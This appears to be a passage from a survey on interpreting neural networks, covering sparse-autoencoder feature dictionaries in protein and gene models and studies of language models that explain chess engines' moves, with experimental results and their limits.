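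A dictionary can have a higher labelling rate and still cover less of biology. Lu and colleagues also counted how many known concepts had a feature of their own. RumiFold had one for 19 of 69 kinds of active site, the places where an enzyme carries out its reaction. ESMC had one for only seven, despite its higher labelling rate, because most of its labelled features detect families of related proteins. For sites that bind other molecules, the counts were 35 of 141 in RumiFold and 17 in ESMC. Coverage of known concepts is probably the more useful measure for someone who wants to write down what a protein model has learned.

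### When a label names the wrong thing

A feature can track one property but be named after another that usually occurs with it. Most of RumiFold's labelled features are active on a few residues in each member of a protein family. If every member of a family cuts other proteins, the labels "recognises this family" and "recognises protein-cutting enzymes" would fit the same examples. Only about 1% of the labelled features are specific to a kind of residue. The best example detects histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons. It scores 0.96 on a scale where 1 means the feature is active on exactly the residues with that annotation. The score for cysteines that form bonds between parts of a protein is 0.75.

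Geneformer gives a clearer example of the problem. Its features have labels such as "cell cycle" and "DNA replication", which suggests that the network has learned how these processes work. Kendiukhov tested this with data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. Of the 100 suppressed genes, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which genes each factor controls, suppressing the factor should change the features associated with those genes.

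Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the factor's known target genes for only three of the 48 factors. Kendiukhov then trained a new dictionary on cells from several tissues and got five matches, none for the original three factors, so the matches look much like chance.

The test is not very sensitive. On average, only two or three features changed for each suppressed gene, which left few chances for a match, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Kendiukhov's earlier study of the same networks' attention, the step that passes information between genes, also found evidence only of which genes are active together. Together, the results make it likely that Geneformer has learned little about which gene controls which. A text that used its labels to explain how the cell cycle works would overstate what the network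 has learned.

Removing a feature is a more direct way to check its label. Kendiukhov did this for 50 of the best-annotated features in Geneformer, which had many database matches, and measured the effect on the network's output. The median effect on the genes named by the label was 2.36 times as large as the effect on other genes, but for 20 of the 50 features it was no more than twice as large. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so removing a feature typically affected the named genes about as much as other genes. That test is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov had to replace the real activity of each gene with a constant.

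### A glossary without the rules for using it

Even a complete set of correct labels would be more like a glossary than a book about proteins. If each of ESMC's 16,384 descriptions took 50 words, together they would fill about eight books of 100,000 words. ESMC's six billion parameters could hold at most about 12,000 such books, by the same arithmetic of two bits per parameter that gave 490 for the chess network. Much of that capacity may be unused or repetitive, but the glossary covers only one of 80 layers and leaves out how the network computes each feature from earlier ones.

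It also leaves out what can be inferred when several features are active together. Hu and colleagues used ESMC's features to classify bacterial and archaeal enzymes into 161 groups. A simple weighted sum of only the 64 most active features of each enzyme ranked the right group first for 78.9% of new enzymes, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar sequences. Yet the best single feature for recognising hydrolases, the enzymes that use water to break bonds, reduced the uncertainty about whether an enzyme was a hydrolase by less than 5%. Its GPT-5 description sensibly mentions the arrangement of residues that many hydrolases share, but doesn't include how much weight to give the feature or what else to look for. The classifier never used the descriptions, so its accuracy is evidence that the features are informative, but not that the descriptions are right.

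Some knowledge concerns pairs of residues, which a label for a single residue can't express. *Structure, Not Sequence* treats pair features separately from single-residue features. ESMFold keeps a list of numbers for every residue and for every pair of residues, and the language model labelled 5,595 single-residue features and 2,972 pair features. The label for a pair feature has to describe how the two residues are related. Chess would also need labels that describe relations, because a pin involves at least three pieces and can't be identified from a single square.

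The labels might be more manageable for one protein. Sal Candido, the lead author of the ESMC paper, says in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that an AI agent can make pretty good guesses about an unknown protein's function when given descriptions of the protein's active features. This is close to the lazy version of Filan's goal. Candido adds that the paper doesn't cover this, so his claim is a developer's impression rather than a measured result. A person would find the same list hard to use because, with 64 active features at each residue, a protein of 300 residues has 19,200 entries, many of them repeats.

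### Noise or new biology

Under the labelling rule, 86% of RumiFold's live features have no name, but the dictionary as a whole captures nearly everything the network needs for one of its tasks. Lu and colleagues replaced the network's own values with the dictionary's reconstruction and asked it to list the functions of 300 proteins. On a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy was 0.774, compared with 0.781 before. The experiment doesn't show how much the unnamed features contribute, because the researchers didn't remove any individual features.

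Some unnamed features probably correspond to real biology that is missing from the database. Lu and colleagues' rule counts a feature's correct response to a protein as an error if nobody has recorded the protein's function, so the scores are lower bounds. Other features may be fragments of a concept that the dictionary has split too finely, or quirks of one network.

A feature that appears in two separately trained networks is less likely to be a quirk of either one. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares ESM-2 with ESM-3, which learned from protein structures as well as sequences. It reports that 78% of the features had a counterpart in the other network, compared with 14.2% by chance. This is evidence that the features aren't random noise, but it doesn't prove that they reflect new biology, because two networks can also share a bias from their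 training data, such as the over-representation of well-studied species.

Kendiukhov also checked whether unlabelled features tend to be active together with labelled ones, and between 95% and 98.5% of the unlabelled features did. But each layer had only six to 12 groups of features, covering nearly all features, so an unlabelled feature was almost certain to share a group with a labelled one. Kendiukhov concludes only that most unlabelled features are not random noise.

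A dictionary may also miss some of what a network computes. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the activations at every pair of positions in a sequence and displays the similarities as an image. The images for a small version of ESMC show unusual patterns, which the author argues sparse autoencoders might not capture reliably. If so, some of the network's knowledge would be missing even from the dictionary's unlabelled features.

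### Using a dictionary to find what nobody specified

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some direct comparisons with simpler methods. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large evaluations on language models. In one, which used 113 yes-or-no questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier using the autoencoder's features did no better than one using the raw activations. In the other, which used 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders after results like these.

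Peng and colleagues think these evaluations tested dictionaries on the wrong task. In each one, researchers chose the concept in advance, which suits a probe. A dictionary's reconstruction also loses some of the information in the activation, which puts a classifier that uses it at a disadvantage. But a probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts. With a dictionary, researchers who want to know which properties of a headline attract readers can rank all the features by how well they predict clicks and then read the labels of the best ones, without having to think of a property like "surprise" beforehand.

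A similar search might help with a chess engine. Researchers could collect positions where the engine's assessment of who is winning differs from a grandmaster's, and rank the engine's features by how well they predict the difference. This would answer part of Segerie's objection that using known concepts to study networks teaches nothing new.

However, Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a limited sense, for a concept that the researcher could not have specified as the answer, even if it is familiar once someone points it out. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, and the discovery is that it predicts clicks. Automatic labels can realistically help find familiar concepts in unexpected places, because a language model only has to recognise them. Labelling a concept that people don't have at all is much harder. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, its agents map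 features "onto known biology from protein databases", so a feature that tracks something new may get the name of the nearest familiar thing.

The MIT researcher Onkar Gujral, who has also used sparse autoencoders on protein models, told MIT News that looking inside much more powerful models could at some point teach people more biology than they already know. To interpret a feature that matches no known biological concept, a biologist would have to study the proteins that activate it, guess what they have in common, and test the guess in a laboratory.

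## Experiments: explanations written from a chess engine's output

For a given position, a chess engine outputs some candidate moves, a score for each in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the continuation it expects after each move. Anyone can paste this output into a language model and ask why the first move is best. The language model isn't given the engine's activations, so its answer comes only from the engine's output and the chess knowledge from its own training. The answers usually read well, which makes it hard to tell the good ones from the bad.

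### Commentary before 2026

Early programs that commented on chess moves mostly followed handwritten rules, because there were few examples to learn from. Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, collected 298,000 pairs of moves and comments from a forum where players annotate their own games. They trained a small network to write a comment from facts about the move, such as which piece moved, what it attacked, and how Stockfish's score changed. Human judges rated the network's plain descriptions of moves about as correct and fluent as the players' own comments. Stockfish's score helped only with comments about how good a move was, as measured automatically by overlap in wording with the players' comments.

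Later systems relied more on engines. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) paired the text generator with a neural chess engine, and *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) used Leela to produce tags that steered the commentary.

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, measured how much this kind of help improves comments on chess moves. Five good amateur players judged comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the language model GPT-4o scored 0.36 for correctness alone and 0.43 with an engine's evaluation. It scored 0.60 when it was also told which concepts, such as king safety, the move had affected most. The forum players' comments scored 0.62. The concepts came from probes on Leela's activations, so the best version used more than the engine's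 output. Together, the evaluation and the concepts more than halved the rate of gross errors, such as illegal moves and pieces that weren't on the board, but misjudgements of long-term advantages remained as common.

### Checking each claim against the board

A comment can mix true and false statements, so a single grade for the whole comment doesn't show which statements are false. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, use a method called ACT-Eval, which splits comments into single claims and checks each one with chess software. In one example, a comment says that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to enter Black's position along the e-file. A language model, GPT-5.4, separates the three claims and chooses a tool for each. The first claim passes because a tool confirms that the queen is on e4. The second fails because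 b4 is not among the squares that another tool lists as attacked by the queen. The third fails because a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

Hebbar and colleagues tested six language models on 325 moves. A classic textbook supplied 75, and annotated games from the 2026 Candidates tournaments, which decide who plays for the world title, supplied 50. The other 200 were the engine's best move and a likely human mistake from each of 100 positions where strong amateurs are likely to go wrong. The models had to write a comment explaining each move to a club player, and four of them did this both with and without chess tools, which included Stockfish's evaluations. For the textbook and tournament moves, the researchers also counted how many of the human annotator's points each comment covered.

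| Model | False statements, no tools | False statements, with tools | Annotator's points covered, no tools | Annotator's points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | not tested | 16.0% | not tested |
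| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | not tested | 13.9% | not tested |

With tools, Gemini's coverage fell only because it often used up its tool calls before writing anything, and an empty comment counts as zero coverage. Newer models may make fewer errors.

The tools were most useful for judging whether a move was good. Of the 265 moves, 41 were real mistakes. Without the tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only five of its criticisms were correct. With them, it caught all 41 mistakes and wrongly criticised two other moves. This judgment is easy to pass on because the engine's output already contains it.

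The reason for the verdict is harder to get right, and a comment can miss it even when all its statements are true. In one position, Black gives check with the queen on h4. Black's own rook stands between that queen and White's unprotected queen. Once White's king steps aside, the rook captures a bishop with check, which opens the line, and Black then wins White's queen. One comment said that the check made Black's queen more active and built up a mating attack. Hebbar and colleagues consider its claims defensible and its verdict correct, but it missed the point of the move. No model covered more than 58.3% of the annotators' points. Choosing the best comment from any model for each position would raise coverage to 83.1%.

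A language model that grades comments without checking them is a poor substitute for this procedure. Kim and colleagues had proposed such a grader, which is given an engine's analysis and a reference comment. Hebbar and colleagues ran it on 451 comments in which at least half of the checkable statements were false, and it gave a third of these comments at least four out of five for relevance. When GPT-5.4 wrote the comments without tools, the grader gave such marks to 96.9% of the mostly false comments and to 96.9% of all comments, so its marks didn't depend on whether the chess was right.

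ACT-Eval also misses errors. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of its verdicts. They agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections, depending on the player, but with only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. The true error rates may therefore be higher than the table shows, although the method also rejects some valid claims. It leaves out purely strategic statements, such as that a side's pieces are well coordinated, because no tool can check them, even though they are often what a learner most wants to understand.

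### Playing from the text

A comment can be factually accurate without helping a player. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) measured usefulness directly by giving the text to a player and seeing how well the player did with it.

They used Stockfish to build a small tree of moves for each chess puzzle. The tree contains only Stockfish's best move on each of the solver's turns. It is limited to the three strongest replies on each of the opponent's turns, because a full tree would have about 35 branches there. A language model then turned the tree into a short description. In the description for one puzzle, Black takes on d6 with the king and has the right answer to each of White's three main replies.

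The player then had to solve the puzzle from the description, against more than one defence. After each of the player's moves, the test tried up to three replies, recorded the player's answer to each, and continued with the reply that the player had handled worst. This matters because a text can describe the expected line perfectly and leave the player helpless after any other reply. At the end, Stockfish scored the final position, and a formula converted the score c, in centipawns, into a probability of winning:

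score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

A level position gives 0.5, an advantage of one pawn gives 0.59, and an advantage of five pawns gives 0.86.

Most of the players were language models. The table shows the average scores on 100 puzzles for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model from the same company. The o3 model wrote all the prose that players received.

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
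|---|---|---|
| Only the position | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Prose written from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Prose written from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same prose after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself, as structured data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish plays every move | 0.877 | 0.877 |

With the first version of the prose, o3 closed three quarters of the gap between its unaided play and optimal play. A second copy of o3 then criticised the text and the first copy rewrote it, for up to three rounds. With the revised version, o3 closed 90% of the gap, as much as it did with the tree. So for a few moves, the engine's choices can be put into words without losing anything this player could use.

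That is less impressive than it may sound, because the prose names the moves, and a player can follow "if White takes the queen, retake with the pawn" without knowing why it works. The text can even misdescribe the position without doing much harm. In its first description of the puzzle above, o3 wrote that the king captures a knight on d6, but the piece was a rook. ACT-Eval would presumably reject that sentence, but a player who followed it would still make the right move.

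Concept names had the opposite problem. They identify real features of a puzzle, such as a fork or an exposed king, but the player still has to work out what to do about them. o3 gained almost nothing from the names. The weaker model gained a lot from o3's prose about the same concepts, partly because o3 had added concrete moves. The engine's moves were not in the prompt, so this advice came from o3's chess knowledge, not Stockfish's. It was also unreliable. For the puzzle above, the concept-based text recommended an illegal capture.

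Revision helped only when the writer was good enough at chess. When gpt-oss-120b revised its own descriptions, o3's score fell from 0.795 with the originals to 0.678 with the revisions. In one revision, gpt-oss-120b described a winning position as lost.

The prose also grew more slowly than the tree. For one short puzzle, going from one reply to five increased the number of moves in the tree from 3 to 11, but the text only about doubled in length. With six replies, some trees were too long for o3's input. The text stayed shorter mostly because the writer cut narration, and in longer puzzles the writer sometimes dropped whole branches. These descriptions shorten a list, and a longer puzzle would need a longer list, whereas players have found a single rule that covers thousands of positions in the ending of king and pawn against king.

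Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's own solution, and ten with a description o3 wrote from the tree.

| Text | Students, one reply | Students, up to three replies | o3, one reply | o3, up to three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
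| The book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| o3's description | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped the students. When the opponent's replies varied, the students gained 0.094 from the book's solutions and 0.076 from o3's descriptions. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation among students, which was about 0.12, so it is weak evidence that the human text was better. The book's solutions were much shorter and gave the main idea, for example that a queen sacrifice wins a piece because a knight fork regains the queen. The descriptions by o3 listed the replies one by one. An idea may be easier than a list to apply to an unexpected reply, but the experiment didn't test this.

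When o3 was the player, it did better with its own descriptions in both conditions. A test with only language models as readers could therefore favour text that suits people less well. The synonyms that worked on language models but made no sense to people are a more extreme case of the same problem.

Because the students had the text in front of them throughout, their scores show that they could follow it but don't show whether they learned anything they could use on the next puzzle.

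How much a text conveys also depends on what its reader already knows. In xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 scored 0.083 without help, 0.388 with prose and 0.453 with the engine's tree. The best possible score was 0.651. In chess, o3 had almost matched the engine when given the tree. The xiangqi tree also spelled out the moves, so o3 apparently combined them with its own judgement instead of just following them, and its judgement was much worse in xiangqi.

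### Testing a reason on new positions

A chess player who asks why a move is good usually wants a reason that applies beyond the next few moves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test whether a reason does this by turning it into a yes-or-no question about a position. The question must be exact enough to run as a short computer program, which they call a motif.

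The experiment began with 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish's best move keeps an advantage worth about a pawn and an alternative loses it. Stockfish then played on from both moves. Later positions reached through the best move, where the advantage remains, form the positive group, and those reached through the alternative, where it is gone, form the negative group. A good motif is true of the positive group and false of the negative group.

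Many worthless motifs also meet that standard. In one of the positions, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positive examples and false in the negative ones, because the two moves happen to lead to different pawn structures. To catch such accidents, Press and Golubev added a third group, of near misses. In these, play continues from the best move until the player with the advantage loses it by making a weaker move. In the near miss they show, the pawn is still on d6, so the motif is true even though the advantage is gone.

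A language model sees four positive and four negative examples and proposes up to three motifs. The researchers then run each motif on 24 new positions (eight positives, eight negatives and eight near misses) and calculate the share it gets right in each group. The motif's score is the lowest of the three shares, so a motif that correctly classifies every positive and negative but no near misses scores zero.

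Direct prompting did badly on this test. The best of the eight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged 17.3%. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, averaged 3.1%. One of its motifs checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first builds a library of general motifs. A language model proposes a motif, and a program checks it on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate one already in the library. After 100 proposals, Fable 5's library had 20 motifs. To explain a particular move, BinProp selects up to three motifs that fit the eight examples and whose two percentages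 differ widely. With BinProp, Fable 5's average rose to 29.6%, and the other seven models' averages also rose.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. A program that in effect tossed a coin for every position would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of its three shares would average about 35%, which is more than any model achieved in chess. Motifs can do worse than a coin because they tend to give the same answer for similar positions, so when they fail, they often fail on a whole group. A motif could therefore gain points just by answering less consistently. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas, often joined by "or", and some of the improvement might come from that.

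Two other results suggest that the score measures something about chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets more often chose the same continuation as Stockfish (correlation 0.66). The researchers also asked 15 titled players which of two explanations better showed why one position was better than another. The players preferred BinProp's explanation to the directly prompted one in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) is compatible with no preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, so even experts don't fully share a standard for a good explanation.

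BinProp also raised all eight models' averages in Go, where KataGo replaced Stockfish. Fable 5's average rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. Direct prompting again produced motifs tied to particular points on the board, while BinProp found more general ones, such as an estimate of territory from nearby stones and a comparison of how many stones each side has in groups close to capture. Most averages also rose in shogi and draughts, but Fable 5's fell in draughts.

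Press and Golubev scored the programs but not the sentences that a reader sees. A script turns the selected motifs into sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites them, and another script checks facts such as where the pieces stand. Some motifs would be hard to put into usable words. One of Fable 5's motifs applies to positions with "a clean point or more up in a fully queenless position", or to level positions with at least two advantages from a list of eight, and it has several further conditions. A player would struggle to check all of this during a game, though a program can do it in a millisecond or two.

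Press and Golubev also ran Cui and colleagues' method on their own test, with Fable 5 as the writer. It scored 2.4%, slightly below direct prompting, and Kim and colleagues' concept-guided method scored 5.1%. Both figures required converting prose into motifs, which may have lost some of the content. The contrast with the puzzle results still makes sense, because a list of moves and replies can be an excellent guide to one puzzle without stating any property that distinguishes good positions from bad ones. A motif states such a property but doesn't tell the player what to do next, and a coach would be expected to do both.

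### True of chess or true of the engine

In all three studies, an explanation passes if it agrees with the board and with Stockfish's moves or scores. Such an explanation is true of the position, insofar as Stockfish is accurate, but it may still be false as an account of how Stockfish chose its move. Press and Golubev acknowledge that their score measures how well ideas separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning".

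No test of this kind could show whether an explanation gives the engine's own reasons for a move. Suppose Stockfish and Leela choose the same move in the same position, with the same scores and expected continuations. A writer who sees only this output has no basis for explaining the two choices differently. But Stockfish searches millions of positions a second with a fast evaluation network, while Leela searches far fewer with a much larger one. If they chose the move for different reasons, an explanation that was right about one engine would be wrong about the other. The networks that learned to add on a circle raised the same problem, because other networks got the same sums right by another method.

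Press and Golubev give a real example from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo played a famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, that its developers estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. BinProp outputs three properties that hold in the continuation after this move but not in those after three alternatives. The alternatives and the evaluations come from KataGo, and the motifs come from language models. Nothing in the procedure involves AlphaGo, so the three properties can't be evidence of why it played the move, though they may be good reasons to play it.

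The engine's output constrains the text to some extent. Cui and colleagues' descriptions are faithful to what Stockfish would play in the branches they cover, because a player can recover those moves from the descriptions. A motif that kept matching Stockfish's scores on new positions, including near misses, would correctly describe part of its behaviour. Someone who only wants to predict the engine's moves may not need more. But this would not prove that anything inside the engine corresponds to the motif, or that the engine would have chosen differently without it.

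Researchers could test the second point without looking inside the engine by editing a position so that the stated reason no longer applies, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the engine still prefers the move. Monroe and Chalmers did something like this when they removed a single pawn and found that their network no longer favored trapping the rook. Near misses come close to this, but they change the position by playing different moves, which also alters other things.

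The first point requires access to the engine's internals. Kim and colleagues take concepts from Leela's activations, even though a separate formula would measure the same concepts more accurately. One reason they give is that if the engine has a defect, its own concepts can help to locate it. More recent systems change what the writer has access to. For example, *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes LLAMIA, which connects a language model to a chess network's internal state, and *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, which chooses the moves it explains.

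The distinction may hardly matter to a chess student. If the move is good and the stated reason is a real reason to play it, the student has learned something true, however the engine chose the move. The distinction matters much more when the system might be wrong. A language model asked to explain a bad move will probably produce a plausible argument for it, and that argument would pass any test that assumes the engine is right. This rarely comes up in chess because engines are now so strong. But suppose a network rates a lung scan as high-risk because of a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on every image. A language model given only the scan and the rating would most likely write about the lungs. Everything it wrote might be true of the patient, but the doctor would still not find out about the mark.

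## Experiments: a language model that reads the expert's internal state

A language model that explains chess moves from an engine's output has to guess why the engine chose them. Researchers can give it more information by feeding it the activations of the engine's network. A language model already processes words as lists of numbers, so it can take in activations, which are also lists of numbers, without anyone first naming what they represent. Two chess systems from the autumn of 2026, LLAMIA and QUEEN, work this way, and other researchers have joined language models to networks that process DNA and proteins.

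### LLAMIA and verbalization debt

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. LLAMIA, the system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, adds latent tokens, which don't come from text. The researchers trained a small converter to turn the activation at a Leela network's second-to-last layer, a list of 1,024 numbers, into 32 latent tokens. The language model processes these along with the words around them.

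Training had two stages, and Leela stayed fixed throughout. The first stage trained only the converter, using five million positions, to produce latent tokens from which the language model could name Leela's preferred move. The second stage used reinforcement learning to train both the converter and the language model on six chess tasks. While it reasons, LLAMIA can call Leela on the current position or on the position after a candidate move.

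The researchers also trained a twin with the same language model, data and rewards but no latent tokens. Each time the twin calls Leela, it gets about 150 tokens of text, typically a list of the top moves with their probabilities and values. LLAMIA gets this text as well as the latent tokens. The verbalization debt is the difference between the two systems' scores:

debt = score with the expert's activations − score with text alone

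The table gives the scores for the smallest and largest language models, which have 4 and 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Twin, 4B | LLAMIA, 4B | Twin, 14B | LLAMIA, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the move of a player with a given rating | 41 | 50 | 45 | 53 |
| The same for grandmasters, players short of time and mismatched opponents | 34 | 43 | 39 | 49 |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | 38 | 58 | 45 | 71 |
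| Rank puzzles by how interesting people found them | 5 | 38 | 8 | 52 |
| Explain the reason for a move | 25.7 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game | 23 | 52 | 40 | 75 |

The first two rows are percentages of moves predicted correctly, and the puzzle rows are rank correlations multiplied by 100. The explanation scores measure overlap in wording with human annotations, and GPT-4o assigned the commentary scores, so debts in different rows can't be compared. The paper's detailed tables give different figures for some of LLAMIA's scores, such as 67 instead of 71 for difficulty and 57 instead of 49 in the second row, but LLAMIA scores higher than its twin in all of them.

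The gap widened throughout the reinforcement learning, and the twin hardly improved on puzzle interest and game commentary. Both systems improved as the language model grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters, but the gap widened on five of the six tasks. The result also held in Go, with KataGo as the expert. The Go version of LLAMIA correctly predicted 48% and 50% of the moves of human players at two ranks, compared with 36% and 39% for its twin.

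The advantage depends on what the latent tokens contain. When the researchers filled them from an ordinary board encoder instead of Leela, the system scored below the twin on most tasks. When they trained LLAMIA with eight of the 32 tokens taken from unrelated positions, its score for puzzle interest fell from 52 to 38. Removing the text but keeping the latent tokens made little difference.

### What the debt measures

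The experiment shows what is lost in one fixed summary, not in the best possible text, so it supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that verbalization is a structural bottleneck. The summary left out the probabilities of most moves, which the paper describes as important for judging how interesting a puzzle is. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program could have printed all their probabilities in a short table. The comparison also favoured the latent tokens, because training adapted the converter to the tasks while the format of the text stayed the same. A fairer comparison would use a system trained to read Leela's activations and write the text that helps the language model most.

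The researchers tried two other kinds of text for explaining moves and commenting on games: a three-line template filled in from the engine's output, and GPT-5's rewrite of that template. Both did worse than giving GPT-5 the engine's text directly, but neither contained anything from inside the network. Kim and colleagues had found that such content can help, using concepts read from Leela's activations.

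In principle, text has room for everything in the activation. The researchers ran Leela with 16-bit numbers, so at ten bits per word, as in the estimate for a whole chess network, the sum is:

1,024 numbers × 16 bits ÷ 10 bits per word ≈ 1,600 words

Such a text would be an unreadable code, but it shows that 150 tokens is far from the limit. Nobody has measured how much of the activation a readable text of a few hundred words could convey.

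The dependence is greatest for puzzle interest, which is also the hardest result to interpret. The correct ranking comes from votes by Lichess users, which were not part of Leela's training. When the researchers trained a small network to predict interest directly from Leela's activations, its predictions had a correlation of −0.07 with the votes. So it is unlikely that Leela's activations already contained a ranking of puzzles by interest that only had to be put into words. LLAMIA seems to have learned to combine Leela's representation of a position with what its own training taught it about people's taste.

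LLAMIA's written comments convey some of what it gets from Leela. Twelve skilled players read comments on 15 positions and estimated who was winning. In the five most complex positions, their estimates correlated with Stockfish's at 0.69 when they had read LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 when they had read the twin's, and 0.15 when they had read none. With so few positions, these figures are rough.

The paper treats this as the clearest human evidence for verbalization debt. But the text the twin received from Leela already included an estimate of who was winning, and the twin could have passed it on in a single sentence. Its comments apparently failed to convey it. That is a weakness in how the twin learned to write, and it doesn't show that the information was impossible to put into words.

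### QUEEN

LLAMIA reads one layer of Leela, whereas QUEEN reads all of them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* describes how the researchers joined a newer Leela network, with 240 million parameters, to SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion. They inserted 16 connecting layers into the language model, each of which reads from a different depth in Leela. For every token of text, a connecting layer works out how relevant each square of the board is and adds a weighted mixture of Leela's lists for the 64 squares to the token's own activation. Roughly,

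d′ = d + tanh(α) · Σ wₛVeₛ

where d is the token's activation, eₛ is Leela's list for square s, wₛ is the weight on that square, and V is a learned matrix. The learned number α starts at zero, so at first the connection has no effect.

To teach the language model to read these lists, the researchers trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers a program could work out. The first questions were about which pieces stood where, and the next were about legal moves, captures and checks. The model then had to answer both kinds about the position after up to eight further moves. It got 96% of the hardest kind right and at least 99% of the rest. None of the questions were about who was winning or why, so this training taught the model to recover the board from Leela's activations but didn't teach it to recover Leela's judgement of the position.

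GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions. The researchers kept the 8,602 that recommended a legal and reasonable move, and used them to teach the model what an explanation looks like. After this training, the model had an Elo rating of 1782.

Most of the later improvement came from a loop modelled on how chess programs search. In a search, the value V of a position p is the best value that the player can reach with one move:

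V(p) = max over moves m of −V(p after m)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. QUEEN's loop does something similar with explanations:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It separately explains the position after each of those moves.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position, under instructions to add no ideas of its own.
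4. The first model trains on the merged explanation, so that it can later reach the same conclusion without visiting the three positions.

The researchers used Stockfish to supervise the process. If all three moves were bad, they replaced the worst with Stockfish's choice. If the model recommended a mistake in one of the later positions, the loop restarted from that position. They also discarded merged explanations whose main line was no better than the model's original one, and replaced the numerical evaluation with Stockfish's. Each round produced between 150,000 and 285,000 examples.

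Seven rounds raised the rating to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's rating of 2730 in fast games on Lichess. The best general language model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated 2201. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so it is uncertain by roughly a hundred points in either direction. That could explain the one round in which the rating fell, from 2539 to 2434.

QUEEN is still weaker than the Leela network it reads, and the paper describes this gap as a form of verbalization debt. LLAMIA's debt is a different quantity, which compares two ways of getting information into a language model. QUEEN receives the activations directly, so the gap could come from the connecting layers, the small language model or the training examples, as well as from having to write an explanation. Training a version to output only moves would show how much of the gap comes from writing explanations.

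To test how much Leela contributed, the researchers trained a version that received a written list of the pieces and their squares instead. It went through the same curriculum and the same training on Sol's explanations. Before the seven rounds, this version lost all 32 of its games, which gave it a rating of 514, compared with 1782 for the version with Leela. It avoided a mistake on the first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9%. A version that kept Leela but skipped the curriculum also had a rating of 514, and scored 1.3% on the puzzles. Leela was therefore essential at that stage, but the researchers didn't run the seven rounds without it, so how much it contributed to the final strength is unknown.

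### Good moves with bad reasons

QUEEN's explanations are less reliable than its moves. Each explanation includes the continuation that QUEEN predicts. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the recommended move was not a mistake in 91.6% of cases, but the whole continuation was free of mistakes in only 68.8%. In about 23% of the puzzles, then, QUEEN recommended an acceptable move but supported it with a flawed continuation. The general language models had the same problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's continuations were free of mistakes slightly less often than QUEEN's.

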